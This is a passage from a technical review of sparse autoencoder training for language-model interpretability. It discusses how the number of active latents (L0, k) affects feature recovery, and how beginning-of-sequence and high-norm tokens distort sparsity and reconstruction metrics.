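Setting $k$ even one away from the true average number of active features damages the learned latents. The post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* uses 20 features, with about 5 active on average, and makes the first one positively correlated with all the others. BatchTopK learned the features perfectly with $k=5$. With $k=4$, the first feature no longer had its own latent and was mixed into all the other latents. With $k=3$, the latents for the more common half of the features were useless. Setting $k=6$ did slight damage, and $k=8$ ruined most of the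 latents.

The number of features varies between samples in all of these models, but BatchTopK still learned the right dictionary when the average was right. This is probably because the features are orthogonal and similar in strength. If a latent's direction is correct, its pre-activation is about 1 when its feature is present and 0 when it is absent, so one threshold separates the two cases on every sample, whether it contains 6 features or 16.

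### Why too few latents mix features

A smaller model with five features shows the mechanism. Each feature is present in 40% of samples, so the true mean number of active features is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started a BatchTopK dictionary at the correct solution and trained it with a mean L0 of 1.8. Training moved the dictionary away from that solution by adding a small amount of feature 0 to each of the latents for features 1 to 4. With a correlation of −0.4, training added a negative amount of feature 0, and with no correlation it added none.

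With a budget of 1.8, some features are present without an active latent, and they add to the reconstruction error. When feature 0 is missing from the reconstruction and latent 1 is active, tilting latent 1's direction slightly towards feature 0 recovers part of what is missing, because feature 0 often accompanies feature 1. The tilt also adds error on samples where feature 1 occurs alone. But for a small tilt $\varepsilon$, the reduction in error is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and the added error only to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always lowers the total error.

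The paper works through a case with two features and one active latent per sample. Feature 1 occurs alone in 40% of samples, both features occur together in another 40%, and the rest are empty. Every feature that occurs has strength 1. The correct dictionary misses feature 2 whenever both are present, which gives a mean squared error of 0.4. If latent 1 points to a 60:40 mix of the two features instead, the error falls to 0.154. A dictionary with one latent for feature 1 and another for the sum of both features brings the error to zero, but neither latent represents feature 2.

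Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for TopK. If any sample contains more than $k$ features, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error, and gradient descent will move away from it. The proof assumes an encoder that reuses the decoder's directions and has no constant terms. Under these assumptions the tilt is always positive, even for features that are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, which contradicts their experiments. The discrepancy probably arises because a trained dictionary's constant term $b_{\text{dec}}$ absorbs the average amount of each missing feature. Mixing then comes only from the part that depends on which other features are present, and that part has the same sign as the correlation.

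In the 50-feature model with a mean L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for a dictionary built from the true features. In the 20-feature model with $k=4$, the errors were 0.42 and 0.53, respectively. Researchers comparing these dictionaries on a sparsity–fidelity curve would therefore rank the mixed one above the correct one. When a variable-count dictionary has lower error than a fixed-count one at equal mean L0, that is good evidence of better features only if the budget wasn't too small.

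The damage from training with too low an L0 is also hard to undo. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training with a mean L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to the correct 11, many latents stayed wrong. Starting at 20 and lowering it to 11 worked.

### Why spare latents do damage too

With too many latents the error no longer singles out the right directions. Take two orthogonal features $f_1$ and $f_2$, and suppose two latents may be active on every sample. The directions

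$$d_a=f_1-0.5f_2, \qquad d_b=f_2-0.5f_1$$

match neither feature. But $f_1=\tfrac{4}{3}d_a+\tfrac{2}{3}d_b$ and $f_2=\tfrac{2}{3}d_a+\tfrac{4}{3}d_b$, so two active latents reconstruct every sample perfectly, and a linear encoder can compute these values. The correct dictionary also has zero error. Training has no reason to prefer it, and there are infinitely many other pairs like $d_a$ and $d_b$. If only one latent could be active on samples with one feature, the wrong pair would fail.

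These are the degenerate solutions that *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes. They affect rare features most, whereas a small budget damages common features first. The post also trained a dictionary on the sum of two reconstruction errors, one computed with too low a budget and the other with too high a budget. With a suitable weighting of the two errors, the dictionary recovered all 20 features, apparently because each error term penalises the mistakes that the other allows.

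How far L0 can exceed the true number of active features without harming recovery seems to depend on the set-up. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained TopK dictionaries with 128 latents on a toy model that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. Each feature is present 5% of the time, so about 1.6 are present on average. The model represents only 22 of the features well. With $k=4$, more than twice the true mean, all 22 had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. With $k=13$, only 11% did, which is no better than chance, since 128 random directions in 8 dimensions would match about 11% of features this closely. The test is lenient at $k=4$ because each feature needs only one matching latent, and the other hundred or so latents don't affect the result.

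### Looking for the correct value without knowing the features

On real activations nobody can compare latents with true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare latents with each other. If two latents have both absorbed some of the same feature, their directions are more similar than they should be. The measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $h$ decoder directions:

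$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(d_i,d_j)\big|.$$

Suppose a fraction $\gamma_i$ of latent $i$'s unit-length direction lies along a shared feature and the rest lies along its own feature. The cosine similarity of two such latents is then $\gamma_i\gamma_j$, which is zero if neither has absorbed anything. One trains dictionaries at many values of mean L0 and looks for the value with the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$.

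In the 50-feature model, the minimum was at 11, the true mean number of active features. It stayed near 11 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the space to 40 dimensions, which forced the features to overlap. JumpReLU dictionaries gave the same minimum, and their mean L0 tended to settle near 11 across a wide range of penalties $\lambda$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to the training method, but the data must also contribute, because if absent features give 0 and present ones about 1, a threshold can move a long way between those values without changing the count.

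They then trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They checked the results with sparse probing, in which a simple classifier tries to detect a known concept from a handful of latents. On layer 7 of Llama, the curve of $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum, as in the toy models. On layer 5 of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a wide range that included its lowest point. Both curves had an elbow at a mean L0 of about 200, below which $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply, and sparse probing worked best near it. Most public dictionaries with a recorded mean L0 have fewer than 100 active latents per token, which is too few by this standard.

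The agreement on Gemma is encouraging but limited, because the probing results agree with the elbow, whereas the toy models justify looking for the minimum. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are far too low. A good sparse probing score also doesn't show that a dictionary has found the model's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding either the directions or the encoder at or near random values. These dictionaries scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72 for fully trained ones.

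On layer 12 of Gemma, a dictionary with a mean L0 of 750 looked better in some ways and worse in others than one with a mean L0 of 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, performed much better at a high mean L0.

### When samples contain different numbers of features

If a budget can be wrong for only some latents, it can presumably be wrong for only some samples too. Suppose samples contain between 2 and 8 features, with a mean of 5. With a fixed $k=5$, a sample with 8 features has three too few latents, which encourages mixing, and a sample with 2 has three too many, which allows degenerate solutions. Raising $k$ to 8 would remove the shortage but leave spare latents in every sample with fewer than 8 features. By this reasoning, no fixed count is correct for data whose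 true count varies, but an average budget of 5 could be.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test this inference. Their theorem supports the part about too few latents, since it applies whenever at least one sample has more than $k$ active features. But they trained no plain TopK dictionaries and only expected their BatchTopK results to apply to plain TopK as well.

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, each present independently with probability 0.00625, so samples contain 20 features on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. They trained four kinds of dictionary with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, even though it uses exactly 20 latents on every sample, which is the wrong number for most of them. BatchTopK, which can vary the number of active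 latents between samples, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features while explaining about two thirds of the variance. JumpReLU also recovered almost nothing. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's rigid constraint leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

Their result shows that a correct mean L0 is not enough, and that a fixed count can work well when the true count varies. It weakens the inference less than it first appears to, because the features were independent, and in the five-feature model too small a budget also caused no mixing when the features were uncorrelated. They also counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, and a latent can pass that test while still mixing in a good deal of other features. The task was also difficult for reasons unrelated to the count. With 20 random directions added together in 100 dimensions,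 even an encoder that used the true directions would find dozens of absent features that looked as strong as a typical present one.

In a second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%. The mean and spread of the true count were almost the same as before, so TopK's drop from 99.9% to 43% must come from the uneven frequencies.

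*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* also reports better recovery with a fixed count. At a mean L0 of about 4, TopK dictionaries recovered 100% of the well-represented features, while dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty recovered 77%. But the L1 penalty also shrinks activation values, so the fixed count is not the only difference between the two methods.

A proper test would vary the spread of the true number of active features while holding its mean constant, and no published experiment seems to have done this on purpose. Some studies remove the spread. In the synthetic data of *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, every sample has exactly 5 features and the TopK dictionaries have $k=5$. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) sums 3 features in every sample and varies only the dictionary's $k$, from 3 to 125.

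The closest thing to a test is another experiment in *Sparse but Wrong*, which varied the correlation in the five-feature model from −0.5 to 0.5. If this is the correlation between one feature being present and another being present, the variance of the count is $1.2+1.92\rho$, which rises from 0.24 to 2.16 while the mean stays at 2. Mixing didn't follow the variance: it was zero in the middle of the range and grew towards both ends, including the negative end, where nearly all samples have close to two features. Correlation therefore seems to matter more than spread, at least for BatchTopK with a budget that is slightly too small, though the result could be different for TopK.

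Larger benchmarks have the same gap. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated samples from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features are correlated and form a hierarchy, in which a specific feature can occur only if its more general parent does. The true mean L0 is 34. They trained dictionaries with 4,096 latents at mean L0 values from 15 to 45, and none was correct. As mean L0 rose, latents missed their features less often but fired more often when the features were absent. The dictionaries' best score for detecting features was about 0.88 out of 1, while classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.97.

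They also made the correlations stronger while holding each feature's frequency about constant. Most dictionaries then explained more variance but detected features slightly less well. The spread in the number of active features must have changed too, but the benchmark tracks only the average. The benchmark does not include plain TopK, and neither does *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which trained 35 dictionaries of five kinds on the same data. The nearest substitute is Matching Pursuit, which chooses $k$ latents one after another. It reconstructed best and recovered features poorly, but its encoder works so differently that these results may be unrelated to the fixed count.

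The effect of the spread alone has not been tested, but it would be easy to test by training TopK and BatchTopK on the original data of Korznikov and colleagues and on a modified version. In the modified version, half of the samples would have 10 random active features and the other half 30. The mean would still be 20, the standard deviation would rise from 4.5 to 10, and the correlation between any two features would be only about 0.001.

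Toy data could also show whether a variable-count dictionary activates more latents on samples that contain more features. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, doubt that BatchTopK does, and call the variation in its count "largely incidental" because several high activations may reflect redundancy or noise instead of distinct concepts. But they tested this on real image and language models, where the true number of active features is unknown.

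### Whether real activations have a true count

Toy data can't show that a real activation contains a definite number of features, because the researcher chooses how many features are active in the toy data. In a comment under *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, its author writes that even with infinitely many features, "hopefully" only a small or finite number are active on any input. This hope is reasonable, but the experiments assume it is true.

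Even in toy data, the correct mean L0 depends on the dictionary's size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries with only 25 latents on their 50-feature model, the best mean L0 was near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features that were active at once. The latents still mixed features somewhat. If real models have more features than any dictionary has latents, the value of about 200 for Gemma would change with a wider dictionary.

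The toy models also make it unusually clear whether a feature is present, because its strength is either zero or about 1, with little in between. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation of the strengths from 0.5 to 10 in *SynthSAEBench*, every kind of dictionary became worse at detecting features, because weak ones were hard to tell from the noise of overlapping directions. They also acknowledge that real features may not be single directions, and that nobody knows how many features or how much correlation a realistic benchmark should have.

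If feature strengths in a real activation fall off gradually, the number of active features depends on the threshold for counting a feature as active. An activation made of features with strengths 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has four features above 0.1 and seven above 0.01, and neither is the true number. One can still measure how many latents a given dictionary activates on each real token and how much reconstruction error remains.

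## Counts measured on ordinary, beginning-of-sequence and high-norm tokens

Bussmann et al. and Ayonrinde each published a histogram of the number of active latents per token on real text. Both histograms have a broad hump of ordinary tokens and a separate peak at much lower counts. That peak comes from the BOS token, a special marker that many language models receive at the start of every sequence.

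### Two histograms

Bussmann and colleagues split web text into sequences of up to 128 tokens and counted the active latents on each token for the BatchTopK dictionary mentioned earlier, whose counts range from one to more than 80. They attribute the peak at low counts to BOS tokens, and see it as an example of BatchTopK using fewer latents on activations that contain little information. The size of the peak fits this explanation, because it contains close to one token in 128, which is the share of BOS tokens when every sequence has the full length.

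They don't say which $k$ or which language model the histogram is for. It could be 16, 32 or 64, on GPT-2 Small or Gemma 2 2B. As noted earlier, the range is too wide for independent latents at all three settings, but how surprising each end of it is depends on $k$. The table gives the distance of both extremes from the mean, in units of the largest standard deviation that independence allows:

| $k$ | Largest standard deviation | A token with 1 latent | A token with 80 latents |
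|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.0 | 3.8 deviations below | 16 deviations above |
| 32 | 5.7 | 5.5 deviations below | 8.5 deviations above |
| 64 | 8.0 | 7.9 deviations below | 2.0 deviations above |

If $k$ was 64 and all the single-latent tokens were BOS tokens, the counts on ordinary tokens might vary little more than they would if latents activated independently. If $k$ was 16 or 32, those counts must vary much more than that, because BOS tokens can't account for counts above 80.

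BOS tokens also widen the overall distribution only slightly. Suppose the mean is 32, one token in 128 is a BOS token with a single active latent, and latents fire independently on the rest. The standard deviation is then at most 6.3, compared with 5.7 if all tokens were alike.

Ayonrinde plotted a histogram of the number of active latents per token for a Mutual Choice dictionary, whose selection rule is nearly the same as BatchTopK's. The activations came from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, in contexts of 64 tokens. The BOS token again produces the lower of the two peaks, but here it has about 10 active latents when one should be enough. Ayonrinde suggests BOS as a test case for future methods. He doesn't give the dictionary size or the mean for this histogram. The experiments kept 0.8% of latents active in dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents, so the mean could be from about 25 to 197.

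Using fewer latents on the BOS token can explain only a very small advantage of BatchTopK over TopK. If 128-token sequences use a mean of 32 latents per token and the BOS token uses only one, the other 127 tokens can use an average of 32.24 each, which is 0.24 more than with a fixed count of 32. In a GPT-2 experiment in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, doubling $k$ from 32 to 64 lowered the FVU by 19%. If the same trend holds for small changes, 0.24 extra latents would lower it by about 0.2%.

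In Ayonrinde's 64-token contexts, using only 10 latents on the BOS token frees 0.24 latents for each other token if the mean is 25 latents per token, and about 3 if it is 197. The actual mean is unknown. Cutting the BOS token to one latent would free another 0.14 for each other token.

### Latents that are active on many tokens

A dense latent is active on a large share of tokens, for instance more than 10%. Such latents add to almost every token's count but do little to distinguish one token from another.

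Ayonrinde provides a way to estimate how large that part is. In the public GPT-2 dictionaries of Gao and colleagues, the frequency of the $i$-th most common latent falls roughly as $1/(i+6.8)$. In a dictionary with 32,768 latents and a mean L0 of 32, the frequencies have to add up to 32, which gives

$$p_i \approx \frac{3.8}{i+6.8}.$$

The most common latent would then be active on 49% of tokens, and 31 latents would be active on more than 10%. Together these 31, fewer than one in a thousand of all latents, would contribute 6.3 to the mean L0, or a fifth of it. This is a rough estimate, because the curve fits best between ranks 100 and 20,000 and the dense latents have ranks below 100.

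The 6.3 is an average, so individual tokens can have fewer of these latents active. If the 31 latents fired independently, fewer than one token in a thousand would activate none of them. BOS tokens are much more common than that in 128-token sequences, and some have only one active latent in the histogram of Bussmann and colleagues. If their dictionary had a similar set of dense latents, nearly all of those latents must be inactive on BOS at the same time.

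Dense latents become unavoidable as the mean L0 approaches the dictionary size, since the average latent is active on a share of tokens equal to the mean L0 divided by the dictionary size. With 2,048 latents and $k=512$, that share is 25%. Gao and colleagues found that many latents in this dictionary were extremely dense. Token patterns explained them easily, but only because a pattern that covers most tokens is trivial. At $k=512$, the dictionaries also became worse at detecting known concepts.

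### Why the first token is unusual

In most language models, attention lets a token receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens, so it attends only to itself. A beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token therefore has the same activation in every text.

Ordinary words become almost interchangeable, too, when they come first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace how this happens in the Llama and Qwen model families. With only one token to attend to, an attention block reduces to a fixed linear map, which turns the activation towards a particular direction $s$. One or two early feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, then react very strongly to that direction. For a few coordinates $c$, their output is approximately

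$$\lambda_c\,(s^\top h)^2,$$

where $h$ is the rescaled activation that enters the block and $\lambda_c$ is a very large number. The result is a massive activation, meaning a handful of coordinates with values often several orders of magnitude above the typical scale. The coordinates all depend on the same $s$, so they grow together and keep nearly the same ratios. In Llama 2 7B, the activations of such tokens point in various directions before the amplification and in almost the same direction afterwards.

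Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary token at the first position in seven models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens produced massive activations there, depending on the model, and the exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. The same tokens rarely produced massive activations at later positions. Delimiters such as periods and newlines can also produce them later in a text. In many early attention heads, a delimiter attends mostly to itself, so it is processed almost like a first token, which can attend only to itself.

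Massive activations are limited to the middle of the network. They stay in the residual stream until late blocks cancel them by adding equally large values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks creates them and the 62nd cancels them, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. A dictionary trained on a middle layer has to reconstruct activations that contain these large values, while one trained on the final output might not.

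Massive activations often occur on attention sinks, the tokens to which later tokens direct much of their attention regardless of the text's content. But attention sinks can also occur without such large activations. When Sun and colleagues trained 7B models with an additional normalisation step after each block, the largest activation value fell from 3,818 to 520. When they replaced normalisation with a bounded function, it fell to 153. In both cases, attention sinks remained and the models predicted text about as well as before. How unusual the first token is as an input to a dictionary therefore depends partly on the language model's architecture.

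High-norm tokens have long activation vectors because a few of their coordinates are huge. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares activation lengths in Qwen3-8B, using contexts of 128 tokens. At layers 7 and 18, about 0.8% of activations were more than 20 times as long as the median. That share is close to one token per context, although the comparison doesn't identify the tokens. Some models have several high-norm tokens in a text.

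### Few latents or thousands

The activation vectors of high-norm tokens nearly all point in the same direction. This can lower the count, because a dictionary with a latent for that direction needs only one active latent to reconstruct most of the vector. But their large norm can raise the count, because pre-activations grow with the norm, so even latents that match the direction poorly may exceed a fixed threshold.

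A rough calculation shows how strong the second effect could be. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents, the pre-activations on an ordinary token follow a normal distribution around zero, and the threshold leaves 32 of them active. If the spread of the pre-activations grows in proportion to the token's norm, a token with twice the norm would have about 1,200 active latents, and one with ten times the norm would have about 6,300.

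Training should discourage unnecessary latents from activating on high-norm tokens, because they can cause very large errors there. Under JumpReLU's plain penalty, each one also adds $\lambda$ to the loss. The vectors for these tokens point in nearly the same direction in every text, so the encoder can learn to keep most latents inactive on them, but only if the training data include such tokens.

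The two histograms can't show the second effect because Ayonrinde and the published training set-up for BatchTopK both normalise each activation, so the BOS activation has no larger norm than any other token's. The effect could appear in ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries whose inputs keep their relative norms, but nobody seems to have published how many of their latents activate on BOS or other high-norm tokens.

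*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports mean L0 and error for several activation rules, which gives some indirect evidence about how many latents high-norm tokens use. In its GPT-2 experiments, high-norm tokens made up 1.4% of all tokens but contributed less than 1% of the error outside the direction they share, so that part of the error mostly reflects how many latents ordinary tokens receive. A JumpReLU dictionary whose thresholds the researchers set from the data and adjusted periodically had a mean L0 of 65.2 and left 14.0% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. TopK with 64 latents on each token left 14.1%. If the JumpReLU dictionary had used 2,000 latents on each high-norm token, ordinary tokens would have averaged only about 38, and the error should have been about a sixth higher on the earlier trend. The dictionary therefore probably didn't activate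 thousands of latents on high-norm tokens.

The results for learned thresholds, the standard form of JumpReLU, are more ambiguous. These dictionaries had a mean L0 of 57.0 and left 16.3% unexplained. When the shared direction was removed before training, the mean L0 rose to 68.4 and the unexplained share fell to 12.0%. The extra 11 latents should have reduced the unexplained share by only about 5%, but it fell by 27%. High-norm tokens may have been activating many latents before the change. But very long activations could also have interfered with training in other ways, and only per-token counts would show which explanation is correct.

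Dictionaries trained without high-norm tokens reconstruct them badly. In another of the paper's GPT-2 experiments, the researchers trained a TopK dictionary only on activations with norms up to ten times the median. On tokens within that limit, its FVU was 0.0930, slightly better than the 0.0944 of a dictionary trained on all tokens. Over all tokens, its FVU was 3.53, much worse than always predicting the average activation. TopK capped the number of active latents at 64 per token. A threshold rule has no such cap, so it might also activate a very large number of latents.

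In the public dictionaries of *Qwen-Scope*, whose training also left out extremely high-norm activations, using more active latents can worsen reconstruction. On all tokens at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, the FVU rose from 1.02 with $k=50$ to 1.10 with $k=100$. Without the 0.8% of activations with the highest norms, it fell from 0.24 to 0.21.

### Which tokens go into the mean

A single token per sequence can change the mean L0 substantially if its count is large enough. If the BOS token has $b$ active latents, the other tokens have $m$ on average, and each sequence has $T$ tokens, the mean is

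$$\frac{(T-1)\,m+b}{T}.$$

The next table compares a hypothetical BOS token that has 2,000 active latents with one that has a single active latent. The last column shows how many active latents the other tokens would have on average if a researcher adjusted the dictionary until the mean, including BOS, was 32.

| Sequence length | Latents on BOS | Mean L0 if other tokens have 32 | Latents on other tokens if mean L0 is 32 |
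|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,000 | 62.8 | 0.8 |
| 128 | 2,000 | 47.4 | 16.5 |
| 1,024 | 2,000 | 33.9 | 30.1 |
| 128 | 1 | 31.8 | 32.2 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 32.0 | 32.0 |

A BOS token that activates thousands of latents can contribute a third of mean L0 in 128-token sequences, and the same dictionary would look much sparser in sequences of 1,024 tokens. If BOS activates few latents, it has little effect on the mean, because its count can't fall below zero. In a TopK dictionary, BOS doesn't inflate the mean, since it gets $k$ latents like every other token. Including BOS in a comparison at equal mean L0 could therefore disadvantage a threshold-based dictionary for reasons unrelated to how it treats ordinary text.

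Researchers differ on whether to include these tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues left special tokens out of their evaluation of JumpReLU. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, three public collections also exclude start, end and padding tokens: Gemma Scope for the Gemma 2 models, its successor *Gemma Scope 2*, and Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B. That paper's own dictionaries keep any special tokens the tokenizer adds, except padding. *Qwen-Scope* filters by length instead of token type and doesn't give the cutoff. The histograms of Ayonrinde and of Bussmann and colleagues include BOS.

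A mean L0 with BOS and one without it are therefore different quantities. Converting between them requires $T$ and $b$, and papers seldom report $b$. The mean without BOS is the better basis for comparing rules because it describes the text readers care about. But a dictionary trained without BOS can't simply be used to replace every activation in a delta loss measurement. The language model's loss was 5.32 with the GPT-2 dictionary trained without high-norm tokens, compared with 4.11 with the one trained on all tokens.

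### How one direction hides the remaining error

High-norm tokens distort measured fidelity even when the number of active latents is fixed. FVU sums squared distances, so a token whose activation has 20 times the norm of the others can count 400 times as much. Since the activations of high-norm tokens share a direction, most of a layer's variance can lie along it.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* separates this part from the rest. Let $w_1$ be the share of variance along the direction in which activations vary most, the first principal component. The FVU is then a weighted average:

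$$\text{FVU}=w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

The first term covers the dominant direction and the second covers everything else, which the paper calls content. TopK dictionaries reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the reported FVU is roughly the content FVU multiplied by $1-w_1$.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, 99.89% of the variance lies along the dominant direction. A dictionary with $k=64$ explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content variance unexplained. The content error was about 890 times the reported FVU.

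The table gives results for five of the models, all with $k=64$. For the last column, the researchers used a separate, smaller sample of text and removed the first position before recalculating the dominant direction.

| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | FVU | Content FVU | Dominant share without the first position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 2.9% |
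| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 66.7% |

The Qwen dictionary is clearly worse than the Gemma dictionary by content FVU, even though its total FVU is more than 100 times lower.

FVU also depends on the length of the evaluation sequences. The paper tested a public dictionary for Pythia-160M, with 32 active latents per token, and measured an FVU of 0.024 with 128-token sequences, 0.063 with 512 tokens and 0.119 with 2,049 tokens. FVU rose about fivefold even though content FVU fell slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178. First positions make up a smaller share of longer sequences, so the dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 88% to 33% and the remaining variance counted for more in the FVU.

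Excluding high-norm tokens can raise or lower the FVU. At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, removing the 0.8% of activations with the highest norms raised the FVU of a *Qwen-Scope* dictionary with $k=50$ from 0.23 to 0.33. At layer 7, it lowered the FVU from 1.02 to 0.24. Two papers that measure FVU on different sets of tokens may therefore rank the same dictionaries differently, even if they report the same mean L0 for each.

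### What a fixed count does on high-norm tokens

A TopK dictionary activates a fixed number of latents on every token. On high-norm tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction, with a squared cosine of 0.01 or more. A single latent pointing exactly in that direction could represent it. Several partly aligned latents can represent it equally well if their other components cancel out, and TopK has no penalty for using the extra latents.

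The number of latents that split this direction depends on the budget. In GPT-2, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found a median of 35 partly aligned latents with $k=32$, 65 with $k=64$, and only about 70 with $k=128$. The particular latents are also largely arbitrary. Across ten models, at most 2.6% of them had a close match in a second dictionary trained from a different random start, while 47–63% of all latents did in the five models where this effect was strongest. A count of 64 on a high-norm token therefore doesn't mean that the token contains 64 concepts. Similar splitting may explain why Ayonrinde's dictionary used 10 latents on BOS, since pooled selection doesn't directly penalise it either.

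On ordinary tokens in Qwen-2.5-7B, about 27 of the 64 active latents (roughly 40%) were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction, compared with 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B. Only about 106 of the dictionary's 5,098 working latents (2%) had this alignment, so the average one must have been active on about a quarter of all tokens, which makes it a dense latent by the 10% criterion. The paper also cites earlier work on Gemma Scope that found pairs of dense latents pointing in opposite directions along the dominant direction.

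Subtracting the mean before training may be one cause. A few activations with extremely high norms shift the mean towards themselves, so subtracting it leaves every ordinary token with the same offset in the opposite direction. The decoder's bias could correct this offset, but training may spread the correction over many latents instead.

### Why dropping the first position works for Llama but not for Qwen

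Dropping the first position reduced the dominant direction's share of variance from about 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly changed it in Qwen-2.5-7B, because high-norm tokens occur at different positions in the two models.

A very small number of high-norm tokens is enough to keep one direction dominant. If one token in a thousand is 100 times as long as the others, its squared length is 10,000 times theirs, and its direction accounts for about 91% of the total squared length. Dropping first positions therefore works only if almost no high-norm tokens occur later. In the paper's evaluation text, first positions made up about 1.3% of all tokens. High-norm tokens made up 1.4% in GPT-2, 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B. Qwen-2.5-7B and Pythia-1.4B must therefore have some high-norm tokens at later positions, and the delimiters that Sun and colleagues describe are likely candidates.

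*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* supports this with an intervention on the language models. It replaced each activation's component along the dominant direction with the average over all tokens. Llama's loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 and Qwen's from 2.58 to 8.44, so both models rely on this component. When the replacement was instead the average for the token's position, Llama's loss stayed at 2.60, so position alone determines everything the model needs from this direction. Qwen's loss still rose to 4.44, because its high-norm tokens don't always occur at the same positions.

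Whether dropping the first position is enough depends on the model and also on whether the tokenizer adds a BOS token. Without BOS, dropping the first position in Llama-3.1-8B left the dominant share at 91%, so some later token must have a massive activation that it doesn't have when BOS is present.

For Gemma-2-2B, dropping the first position reduced the dominant share only from 77% to 67%, but dropping all special tokens reduced it to 15%. This is probably because many sequences had padding before the BOS token, so the first position often wasn't BOS. Masking special tokens also works well for most of the Gemma Scope dictionaries, whose median content FVU is at most 5% higher than the total FVU. For Gemma Scope 2, the median content FVU is about twice the total FVU even with special tokens masked.

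A more general solution is to remove the dominant direction instead of particular tokens. The paper subtracts each activation's component along that direction, trains the dictionary on the remainder, and adds the component back at the end, which requires storing one extra number per token. In Qwen-2.5-7B, with TopK and $k=64$, this reduced content FVU by 34% and delta loss from 0.115 to 0.065. Using 63 latents plus the extra number kept 99% of the improvement in content FVU, so the improvement did not come from storing an additional number.

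About two thirds of Qwen's improvement came from high-norm tokens, where 64 latents became available for the rest of the activation. The error on ordinary tokens fell by 15%. In the other models, content FVU fell by only 1–5%, and about 84% of GPT-2's gain was on ordinary tokens.

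## How the number of latents needed changes with position and text

Apart from the first token, a token late in a text has more context before it than an early one, so its activation may contain more for a dictionary to reconstruct. The number of latents needed may also depend on the kind of text.

### Reconstruction error along a sequence

Gao and colleagues found that activations at later positions were harder to reconstruct and guessed that they contain more features. Their TopK dictionaries use the same number of latents at every position, and they scale all activations to unit norm, so differences in norm can't explain the result. However, their contexts were only 64 tokens long.

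Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, measured how reconstruction error changes over 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens. They used JumpReLU dictionaries with about 131,000 latents from the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error starts close to zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens. After that, the pattern depends on which activations the dictionary reconstructs. For the outputs of attention blocks, the error is essentially flat after about 100 tokens. For the outputs of feed-forward blocks (MLPs), it peaks near the tenth token and then declines slightly. In the residual stream, it keeps rising and levels off more gradually. Other layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels gave similar curves.

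Their explanation is that attention gathers information from distant tokens, so it has more information to use when there is more context. Much of what feed-forward blocks process is local patterns, such as short sequences of words. Delta loss also seemed slightly lower on the first few tokens, but it was too noisy to show the effect of position clearly.

An earlier result seems to show the opposite. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, the content FVU of a Pythia-160M dictionary fell slightly when the evaluation sequences became longer, even though their larger share of late positions would be expected to raise it. The likely reason is that FVU divides the error by the variance. If activations at late positions also vary more from text to text, the error can grow while FVU falls.

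### What the error implies about counts

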